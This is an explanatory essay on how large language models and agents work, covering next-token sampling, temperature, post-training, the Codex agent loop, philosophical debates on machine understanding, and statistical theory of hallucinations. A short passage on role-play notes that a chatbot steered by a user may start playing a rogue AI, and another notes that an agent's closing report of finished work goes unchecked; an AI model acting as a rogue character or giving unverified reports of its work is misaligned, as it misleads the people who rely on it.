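# Language models as probabilistic text predictors: understanding, self-knowledge and the reliability of AI agents

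## How a language model produces text and how an agent is built on it

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates how likely each possible word or part of a word is to come next. To write, the program picks one of those pieces, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. So do AI agents, which connect a language model to other software so that some of the text the model produces triggers actions, such as opening a file, running a program or sending an email.

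Official guidance tends to describe language models in a sentence or two. The UK government's *AI Insights* (December 2025 version) calls them "probabilistic models" which predict the likeliest output for a given input and "do not understand the content or meaning of the words". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns judges in England and Wales that a chatbot gives "the most likely combination of words", which may not be the most accurate answer. In ordinary conversation, people often go further and conclude that an opaque text predictor with no grasp of its task can hardly explain why it did something or know whether its next attempt will work.

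The view of language models as probabilistic text predictors combines four claims: a model draws its output from a probability distribution that it learned from data; its workings are opaque; it does not understand what it reads and writes; and it has no reliable self-knowledge, so its reports about its own reasons, abilities and prospects are worth little.

The claims need different kinds of evidence. Reading the code shows where the output comes from, but how opaque a model is depends on how far researchers have got in interpreting networks, and testing a claim about self-knowledge requires comparing the model's reports with its behavior. The claims also don't imply one another. For example, a pocket calculator understands nothing even though its workings are fully transparent, and people understand a good deal even though their brains are highly opaque.

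People often answer findings about how models behave, whatever the finding, with "It only predicts the next token." *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a behavioural study in which three models gave diverging results, has a good answer to this. It argues that prediction is the mechanism behind the pattern of results, but that nobody could have worked out from that mechanism why the pattern has the shape it has or why the models differ. The mathematician Geordie Williamson goes further in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026). He accepts that models predict text and concludes that a system which does so very well must have some sort of understanding.

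### From text to probabilities

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 10,000 to 100,000. In Williamson's example, "I've never tickled an echidna!" becomes ten tokens, three of them ("ech", "id" and "na") for the word "echidna". A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces the next token: the instructions, the question, any documents, and whatever the model has written so far.

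Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, a task usually called next-token prediction. The probabilities are conditional on the context, such as the probability of "na" given that the text so far ends in "echid". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, did something similar by hand with whole words in 1948. He opened a book at a random page, read until he found the last word of the text he was building, copied the word after it, and repeated this. The result looks like English for three or four words at a time. Predicting from counts of longer sequences soon fails, because most reasonable sequences have never occurred anywhere. When Williamson wrote, a Google search did not find "tickled an echidna" on the internet, so a model that only counted would give the phrase a probability of zero.

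Neural networks get round this by turning each context into a long list of numbers. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains, contexts with similar continuations end up with similar lists, so what the network learned from one context carries over to others that its training text never contained. From the list the network computes one score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

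p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, the sum is over every token u in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting outside the network. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1, so any set of scores gives a valid probability distribution.

In a vocabulary of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials at temperature 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. They add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by the temperature doubles every score before the exponential is taken, and the probabilities become 87%, 12% and 2% (which add up to 101% because of rounding). At temperature 2, the leading token falls to 51%. The order of the tokens never changes. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026)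 points out that temperature doesn't change the model's knowledge, only how readily the system picks less likely tokens from the existing distribution.

The scores come from training. In pretraining, which is the first stage, the network starts with random parameters and gives every token roughly the same chance. It then processes trillions of tokens of existing text. At each position it assigns a probability to the token that really came next, and the loss at that position is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the actual next token was the one with 67%, and 2.41 if it was the one with 9%. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains the loss as how "surprised" the model is. Over a whole text it is

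L(θ) = −Σ_i log p_θ(t_i | t_1 … t_(i−1))

where θ stands for the network's parameters and t_i for the token at position i. An algorithm called gradient descent changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this a great many times. Williamson shows what this looks like for a tiny network that learns from Shakespeare. Asked to continue "to be or not", it gives random letters after 200 steps. After 1,000 steps there are real words and a speaking part for Coriolanus, and after 2,400 a passable imitation of a play.

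*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves that a network trained only to predict the next token can learn to produce longer passages that resemble real text. The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots. If such a network is large enough and its training minimises the next-token loss, no test program of limited length that examines the next k tokens can distinguish the network's continuation from the real one. The necessary size grows only polynomially with k and does not depend on the length of the document.

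### Why "the most probable text" is inexact

The judges' guide is fair enough as a first approximation. Taken literally, it goes wrong in three places.

Most systems sample the next token, drawing it at random according to the probabilities, so the 9% token in the example comes up about one time in eleven. Always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding) is possible, but it produces flat text that falls into loops. The difference grows with the length of the text. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, the chance that sampling picks it ten times in a row is about one in 2,900.

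Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so sampling can pick an implausible one. If all the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability, as Aboulalaâ supposes, at least one is almost certain to be picked over 500 tokens, and the text after it builds on the mistake. Operators therefore usually exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold a share p of the probability, so the set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of it. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to a temperature of 1.0, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using 0.6 with a p of 0.95. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer changes the temperature, top-k or top-p from its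 default. Where the temperature can be set to zero, the system picks the most probable token each time, though in practice the output still varies somewhat.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the most likely first token may not begin the most likely text. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A has three possible continuations, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and B has two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Greedy decoding picks A and then its most likely continuation, a sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The most likely sequence starts with B and has probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

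Turning down the temperature makes this worse. At 0.5, A's share of the first token rises from 60% to 69%, because temperature acts on one token at a time and ignores what comes after. Sharpening the probabilities of whole sequences by the same amount would put B slightly ahead, at 52%. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two procedures differ in general, and argues that the difference matters for reasoning, where a vague opening may have many less likely continuations while the right opening has a single highly likely one. Beam search looks for likely sequences by extending several candidate texts at once and dropping the less likely ones. It works well for translation, but in open-ended writing the most likely text tends to be short, bland or repetitive, and Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems no longer use beam search.

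Then there is post-training, which changes what the probabilities are probabilities of. After pretraining alone, a likely answer is one that would probably have come next on the internet. Williamson compares such a model to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as ready to insult, lie or talk gibberish as the pages it learned from. In post-training, developers reward the outputs that people prefer or that pass some test of correctness. In the standard formula the aim is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for moving away from the model as it was before. Aboulalaâ gives the solution:

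π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

The new probability of an answer to a prompt is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. Suppose the old model gives a rude answer with probability 80% and a helpful one with probability 20%, and the rewards are 0 for the rude answer and 1 for the helpful one. The probability of the helpful answer then rises to 65% if β is 0.5 and to 93% if β is 0.25.

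Real training pipelines are more complicated than this, and the leading companies keep most of the details secret, but the formula is enough to show why a chatbot is not an average of the internet. Its output still comes from a learned probability distribution, but that distribution now depends on what developers chose to reward. If they rewarded correct proofs or working code, those became more probable.

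### Reasoning text and the agent loop

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model samples this reasoning text, also known as chain of thought, in the same way as any other text. The steps affect the answer because they become part of the context. A model that has just written "17 × 6 = 102" assigns different probabilities to the next line than one that has to produce the final total straight away. The steps may not accurately describe how the network reached its answer, which matters for the self-knowledge claim.

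An agent adds one more piece of software. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, put it as a sum: an agent is a language model plus a harness, the ordinary program that prepares the model's input, carries out the actions it requests and feeds back the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, when a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file:

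1. The harness assembles the context. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools with their formats, the limits on what the agent may do, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request.
2. The model produces some reasoning text about adding the diagram, and then a tool call: a few tokens in a fixed format that name the tool "shell" and the command "cat README.md", which prints the file.
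3. The harness recognises the format, runs the command on the user's computer and appends the contents of the file to the context.
4. The harness sends the whole context, now longer, back to the model, which produces the next piece of reasoning and the next tool call. This can go on for hundreds of rounds.
5. At some point the model's output contains no tool call, only a message to the user that it has added the diagram. The harness takes this as the end of the turn.

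In step 2 the model only produces text, and the harness opens the file. The file contents in step 3 are text that the model did not write, so they can contradict what it wrote earlier, including a wrong guess about the file. This is the main difference between an agent and a chatbot that continues its own text at length.

The model generates the closing message in step 5 by the same sampling as everything else it writes. Nothing in the basic loop compares "I added a diagram" with the README. A software test or another outside check can do that, but only if the model requests one or a developer has built one in.

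The model itself carries little over from one request to the next. Anthropic's interface for developers is stateless, so the developer's program has to resend the earlier turns of a conversation with each new request, and Codex does the same. The context has a maximum length, and when a session approaches it, Codex replaces the history with a condensed version and continues from that. An agent that later describes what it did an hour ago may be working from this condensed version. The user may also have less information than the model. In Bolin's trace, the reasoning comes as a short readable summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can open.

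### What "black box" means here

*Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), a review, defines a black box as something whose inner mechanisms are unknown to the observer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) follows the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in distinguishing systems that their owners keep secret from systems that are too complicated for anyone to follow. Rudin's example of secrecy is a program American courts use to estimate the risk that an offender will reoffend. Judging by its documentation, the program would be simple enough to understand if its owner published it.

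If a language model's weights (the parameters set by training) can be downloaded, anyone can read every number in them and repeat every step of the calculation. The same context and weights always produce the same scores, and randomness enters only when the system draws a token. These models are opaque because their weights come without labels, not because of sampling. GPT-3, which is small by current standards, has 175 billion weights, and a single weight means nothing by itself. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the positions of the numbers but leaves every output probability the same.

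Reading the weights therefore shows exactly what the model will compute, but almost nothing about why that computation yields a sensible reply. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) makes this point about language, noting that access to a machine's parameters does not reveal exactly how it uses a word. This opacity is a matter of degree, however, and depends on the state of research. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), methods for reading the network have so far partially explained processes simpler than the abilities that people most want explained. A black box in this sense is something nobody has understood yet, though it may still contain something to understand.

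### Calibration

A stated probability might help a user decide whether to trust an answer when the weights and the closing message do not. Its usefulness depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, and so on for other probabilities. A single day cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated, since rain after a 20% forecast does not make the forecast wrong. A calibrated forecast can also be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

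Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, because the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of tokens in the text. As Aboulalaâ stresses, these are probabilities that a token comes next, not that a statement is true. Suppose that 30% of the sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney". A perfectly calibrated model gives Sydney a probability of 30%, even though the capital is Canberra. Post-training then tends to damage even this kind of calibration, because it concentrates probability on the preferred answers without making them correct more often, so the model's probabilities are too high.

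## Philosophical arguments about whether a text predictor can understand

Decades before ChatGPT, philosophers were arguing about whether computers understand language. The most famous argument, from 1980, was about a program that answered questions about short stories set in restaurants. Much of the disagreement since then comes from people using "understand" to mean at least four different things.

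Suppose that Anna has learned the Paris metro from books and has never been to France.

She understands it in the sense of competent use if she gives people the right directions, including for journeys that none of her books describe. The evidence for competent use is performance on new questions, though performance can mislead. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) points out that a language model can succeed because the test questions were in its training text or some superficial cue revealed the answer. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested.

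Anna has an internal model if she works out her directions from something like a mental map rather than a long list of memorised routes. For a language model to have one, Millière and Buckner require that some pattern of activity inside the network carry information about the subject matter, and that the network use that information to produce its output. Researchers test the first condition by trying to read the information off the activity, and the second by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes to match. Similarly, if someone could delete Châtelet station from Anna's mental map, only her routes through Châtelet should change.

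Grounding is a connection between words and the things they stand for. Anna might not recognise Châtelet if she stepped off a train there, but when she says "Châtelet" she still seems to be talking about that station. Some philosophers think this is enough for grounding, while others think she would have to be able to recognise the place. So it matters whether a model learned its words only from text or also from photos, sensors or the results of its actions, but what follows from this depends on which theory of meaning one accepts.

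Conscious grasp is the experience of something making sense, as when a confusing sentence suddenly becomes clear. Researchers have no agreed test for it in machines. A model's statements about its own experience are poor evidence, because it learned to write from people who describe their own experiences. Researchers can instead compare the network's design with what theories of consciousness require.

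A system can have some of these four without the others. A satnav gives directions competently using an internal map, and its satellite receiver links that map to the actual road, but hardly anyone thinks a satnav is conscious.

### The Chinese Room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argued against "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about stories. If a man in a story got a burned hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, though this wasn't in the story.

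Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A rule book in English tells him which symbols to hand out in response to which other symbols, going by their shapes alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call one batch a story and another batch questions, or that they call the symbols he hands out answers. The rules are so good that his answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

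Searle argues that he can carry out the program without understanding Chinese, and that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks. He concludes that running the program isn't enough for understanding Chinese and, since the argument doesn't depend on the program's details, that no program is enough.

SIUE's *Searle*, a set of course notes, gives a later and more formal version of the argument. Programs are purely formal (they have syntax), and minds have contents (semantics). Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics, so programs are not sufficient for minds. The notes defend the premise about syntax by arguing that the same system of symbols can be interpreted in any number of ways.

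Critics mostly dispute the inference from the man's lack of understanding to the machine's. Proponents of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they argue that the whole system does, which includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The man corresponds to a computer's processor, and defenders of strong AI never thought that the processor alone understood anything.

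Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is then inside him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

A chess example shows a weakness in this inference. Suppose the rule book encodes a strong chess program in a notation the man can't decipher. Once he has memorised it, he produces winning moves without knowing that he is playing chess. The skill is real, but it belongs to the procedure he carries out rather than to him in any ordinary sense. Searle would say that understanding, unlike skill at chess, takes more than the right outputs. That may be true, but then the thought experiment relies on this view of understanding and can't establish it. Searle accuses the systems reply of begging the question, but the charge applies about equally well to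 his own answer.

Two other replies change the machine. The robot reply puts the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the man in the room might then receive some symbols from the camera and send out others that move the robot's legs, but he would not know this. The brain simulator reply has the program copy every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker. Searle replaces the neurons with water pipes and has the man open and close the valves according to the rule book. He argues that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

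The water-pipe example shows that Searle's argument, if it works, applies to every program, including a perfect simulation of a human brain. It isn't specific to text prediction, so anyone who uses it against ChatGPT should be ready to use it against the simulated brain as well. No test result could count against it either, since Searle grants perfect answers from the start. He therefore grants competent use, and Schank's program even contained a representation of ordinary facts about restaurants. But he denies that the program has intentionality, the property that thoughts have of being about something. The argument is most persuasive about conscious grasp, because Searle appeals to what the man in the room can tell from the inside.

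The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's argument as aiming to show that digital computers can't understand language or think, now or in the future. Searle's own conclusion is a little narrower: nothing understands solely because it runs the right program. He accepts that machines can think, since he counts people as machines, and he thinks whether other materials could have the causal powers of a brain is an empirical question. He doesn't say which of those powers matter, so his argument can't be used to check whether a particular chip has them.

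### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), ask a question that Searle leaves aside: could a system learn meaning from text in the first place? They use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, or what people want to get across. The relation M contains the pair (e, i) if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out the intent i from the expression e. When someone says "Open the window!", the listener has to work out which window the speaker means and what they want done with it.

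They argue that a language model's training data contains only the expression from each pair, not the intent. Nobody can learn which intents go with which expressions from the expressions alone, however many there are, so a system that learns only from form can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it, the octopus can answer convincingly with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that after similar messages. Then a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks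 for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it has no idea what sticks or bears are. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it A's request.

Models have improved a lot since then. According to Millière and Buckner, they can converse fluently on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who claimed only that a system trained on form would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" test, but asking how to fend off a bear with sticks no longer seems to be such a test. Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, because people constantly find new things to talk about. This assumes that the octopus can only memorise,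 whereas neural networks also generalise.

The premise that text contains only one half of each pair is also doubtful, as another of Bender and Koller's examples shows. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code on GitHub without seeing a program run, and then has to execute one. They consider this hopeless, but they concede that real Java code includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. They think a learner could use these tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, but this seems unnecessary. If a file contains the line "assert add(3, 4) == 7", a network that can work out the sum will predict the 7 better than one that can't, and training rewards better predictions. Ordinary text also contains many questions with their answers and plans with their results.

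Bender and Koller limit their claim to systems that learn only to predict text. They explicitly exclude training data that links language to something else, such as photos, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or reading tests with marked answers. Current chatbots also undergo post-training, and many take images as input. The argument may still be right about a model that has only been pretrained on text, but applying it to ChatGPT requires further justification.

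Some philosophers reply that even a model trained only on text could use words that refer to things in the world. They draw on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a name refers through a chain of uses that goes back to the naming of the thing. A pupil who picks up the name "Aristotle" in class and thinks that Aristotle was a Roman emperor is still referring to Aristotle, even though the belief is false. Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, suggest that a model's words could inherit their reference from human writers in the same way. But Kripke required speakers to intend to use the name as their source did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Koch answers that the model's design can take the place of this intention because it makes the model reproduce existing patterns of use, while Pepp drops the requirement.

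If the reply works, reference is rather easy to achieve. Lederman and Mahowald compare language models to cultural technologies whose output has meaning because the human text behind it does. A library can be full of meaningful sentences without understanding them.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, turn from meaning to knowledge, arguing that people constantly gain new knowledge from existing knowledge without direct contact with its objects, and that human writing contains an enormous amount of knowledge. Most people who know that Jupiter has moons have only read about them. A defender of the octopus argument can answer that these readers had already seen the Moon. This reply rests on a point made by the psychologist Stevan Harnad, that nobody could learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more Chinese.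 The two sides disagree about whether each learner needs some contact of its own with the world, or whether the contact of the people who wrote the text is enough.

Bender and Koller also cite studies of language learning in children. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when they heard them from a person in the room but not from a recording. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but much weaker evidence about what a system could extract from trillions of tokens, which no child sees.

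### Stochastic parrots

A year later, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) built on the octopus argument and introduced the famous term "stochastic parrot" for a language model. Most of the paper is about the harms of ever larger models, such as the biases they pick up from the internet. The term comes from a passage on why people find the models' output meaningful. The passage describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to the probabilities with which the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning".

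The paper supports this in two ways. First, in experiments, models that did well on tests of language understanding did much worse once researchers removed accidental cues from the questions. Second, people who read a text automatically build a picture of its author and of what the author wants to say, even when there is no author, so the coherence they find is partly their own work. The paper gives the example of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's translation software rendered it as "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him because the translations looked like something a person might mean.

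The point about readers is a good one, and it explains why an answer's fluency is almost worthless as evidence of understanding. But the point isn't evidence against understanding, because readers interpret what real people write in the same way.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that a language model's text can't rest on any model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They infer what the trained network lacks from what its data lacked. This inference is somewhat plausible for communicative intent but much weaker for an internal model of the subject matter, since the data contains plenty of information about the world and a network might organise it in a useful way. Whether it does so is an empirical question.

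Millière and Buckner report that language models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they demonstrably produce new text. They add that the main concern behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" was always meaning, not rote memorisation. Popular usage has conflated the two.

### Training objective and mechanism

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common argument that a language model can't reason or understand because it only predicts the next token. They object that the argument ignores post-training, in which developers optimise the model for other things, and that it treats the training objective, the quantity that training improves, as a full description of what the resulting system does. Other philosophers have made the same point by comparing training to natural selection, which favours whatever leaves more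 offspring. Eyes evolved because they helped animals leave more offspring, but that isn't a full description of what an eye does.

A network could complete "48 + 76 =" by recalling a stored answer, using rough rules about which digits are likely, or adding the numbers. All three mechanisms might predict "124", and they might even have the same loss on a sum that was in the training text. The training objective is the same in each case, so the network's mechanism can't be inferred from it.

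The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a list of all possible conversations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 different sequences of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real network cannot store them all, so it has to generalise somehow. But it may do so without understanding, by relying on a large collection of shortcuts that fail on unusual questions.

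The reply shows that a language model's training objective alone doesn't rule out reasoning or an internal model. It doesn't show that any particular language model has either, and Gomes and Shyam, who defend a version of the reply, say it implies nothing positive about the abilities of current systems. The reply also doesn't counter Searle's argument, which applies equally to a program that really adds and one that looks up the answer.

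In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan accepts that training may produce unexpected mechanisms inside the network, but argues that they can't in themselves be sensitive to truth, because the network has nothing outside the text against which to check its words. Shanahan holds that fine-tuning on human ratings changes little, because the model still predicts which words are likely to come next, though these are now words that the raters would approve of.

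Mollo and Millière, however, argue that when developers fine-tune a model by rewarding factually accurate answers, training strengthens the internal states that help produce those answers, and tracking the facts becomes the function of those states. Millière and Buckner's survey also presents this argument. It seems right to me about what rewards can do, though how far it goes depends on the rewards.

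 Raters may approve of a false answer that sounds good, whereas a proof checker accepts only valid proofs.

### When "believes" is the right word

In Shanahan's example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot, which gives the same answer. Shanahan thinks that the underlying model, at most, knows that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow certain other words, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. The difference is clearer with the nursery rhyme "Twinkle, twinkle, little star", where someone can know that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle" even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact.

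Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects the conclusion many readers drew from this, that language models are mere predictors and could never have beliefs. Shanahan's question was always when it is appropriate to use a word like "believes" without caveats, not what models fundamentally are. The word normally applies to people and animals that find things out and change what they do as a result. In Shanahan's example, a person can walk over to a pot, look inside to see whether it has water in it and report back, but a simple chatbot can't.

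The need for caveats therefore shrinks as developers add abilities to the system. It is greatest for the bare model, which does nothing until other software runs it. It is smaller for a chatbot, smaller still for systems that take in images, fetch web pages or run code, and smallest for a robot that moves around and looks at things. By this standard, a programming agent falls between a chatbot and a robot if it opens a file, finds that its guess about the contents was wrong and changes its plan, because it has checked its guess against the world in a modest way.

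One can object that words often come to apply to new kinds of things. "Fly" applied to birds and insects long before there were aeroplanes, and nobody now adds a caveat when saying that a plane flies. Cappelen and Dever, in a defence of AI cognition that Millière and Buckner discuss, go much further than Shanahan. They argue that people constantly and literally describe chatbots as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so the ordinary description already justifies attributing both. Goldstein and Levinstein, more cautiously, think that models have internal states that represent the world but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the question.

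It is also unclear whose beliefs a chatbot's statements would express. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character. Hidden text at the start of a conversation introduces a helpful assistant, and the model continues the conversation as such an assistant plausibly would. If the user steers the conversation towards a science-fiction plot about a rogue AI, the model may start to play the rogue AI.

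On this account, a language model differs from an actor, who usually knows the part in advance, because it keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text grows. The argument for this uses the game of twenty questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object can play without choosing one, as long as its answers are consistent with each other. If an apple, a cherry and a tomato all fit the answers so far, it may name the apple at the end, then name the cherry if the user regenerates that last reply. A player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

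Shanahan and colleagues note that a system could commit to an object by writing it down where the user can't see it. Models that produce reasoning text can do this. The account also concentrates on models before post-training, and post-training makes one character much more probable than the rest. The account remains useful for thinking about false statements. A model whose training text ended before the 2022 World Cup may state confidently that France, the 2018 winners, are the champions. It is playing a well-informed person whose knowledge ends before the 2022 tournament. Shanahan and colleagues say the model neither believes this in good faith nor lies about it, because there is no real speaker behind the role.

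The distinction between playing a role and taking real actions matters less for agents, because an email sent by a character has the same effects as one sent by a person. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the distinction begins to look moot once the system can send emails.

### The present state of the debate

Philosophers come closest to agreement on whether language models understand consciously. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. Some hold that consciousness depends on the biology of living bodies. Others think a machine could be conscious in principle, but that transformers lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain internal states, or a global workspace, which is a central store that shares information between specialised parts of the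 system. But in a survey of US adults that Colombatto and Fleming published in 2024, 67% attributed at least some consciousness to ChatGPT, and people who used it more tended to attribute more.

There is no such consensus on competent use, internal models or grounding. Millière and Buckner describe the disputes as "starkly polarized" and say that researchers don't even agree on how to settle them. For example, two researchers can agree on every result and still disagree about whether models reason, because they define reasoning differently. On a demanding account, reasoning means accepting a conclusion because one takes the premises to support it. This requires beliefs, so anyone who denies that models have beliefs must also deny that they reason. On a less demanding account, a system reasons if it applies general procedures that work on any subject, and experiments and inspection of the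 network can decide whether it does.

Millière and Buckner think the evidence is strong for grammar, where altering a network's internal record of whether a noun is singular or plural changes the verb it produces. They also find good evidence of an internal model in a small network trained on the moves of a board game. They consider it still controversial whether models trained on ordinary text have anything similar for the real world.

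## What statistical theory says about the errors of a text predictor

Statisticians can predict some of a language model's mistakes without looking inside it, because the mistakes follow from what training rewards. Most of this theory is about hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states confidently. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

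Language models repeat some of the many errors on the internet, but this doesn't explain all their errors. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining leads to falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, even if the training text contains no falsehoods.

### The is-it-valid problem

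The proof compares producing a valid text with recognising one. Someone who can't tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones will presumably make mistakes when asked for a birthday, and the theorem expresses this idea as an inequality.

A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts, V, and errors, E, where an error is any text that contains at least one falsehood. The training text comes from a distribution that contains only valid texts and gives each text x the probability p(x). The model gives x the probability p̂(x). The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E, which is how often it produces a text containing a falsehood if the system samples at temperature 1.

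In the is-it-valid problem, half of the test examples are valid texts, drawn according to p, and the other half are errors, drawn with equal probability from E. Any language model can take this test. The tester counts a text as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as rejected otherwise. The share of wrong verdicts is err_iiv. Theorem 1 then states:

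err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. δ measures miscalibration. If A is the set of texts that the model accepts, δ is the absolute difference between the total probability the model assigns to A and the true probability of A, |p̂(A) − p(A)|.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test mixes valid texts and errors. If the model accepts a false text, it must give that text a probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

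Suppose the model rejects valid texts that together make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its own probability to texts it rejects. Very little of this can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each rejected one gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.

Pretraining keeps δ small because a large δ means that a simple change to the model would lower the loss. Suppose the texts in A make up 80% of the training distribution, but the model gives them a total probability of only 70%. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and shrinking the others to compensate, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the loss with respect to this factor, so δ is zero wherever such a change can't lower the loss. The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to make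 the change.

A small δ is a weak requirement, since even a model that gives every plausible text the same probability has a δ of zero. But a model that never makes errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" has a large δ because it gives that answer a far higher probability than it has in the training text.

The theorem applies to any system that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it uses tokens or transformers. The 2025 version of the paper points out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The errors come from fitting a distribution to a limited amount of text, so it is slightly inaccurate to blame them on next-token prediction.

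### Birthdays, capitals and spelling

A second theorem extends the inequality to questions and answers. The term |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know".

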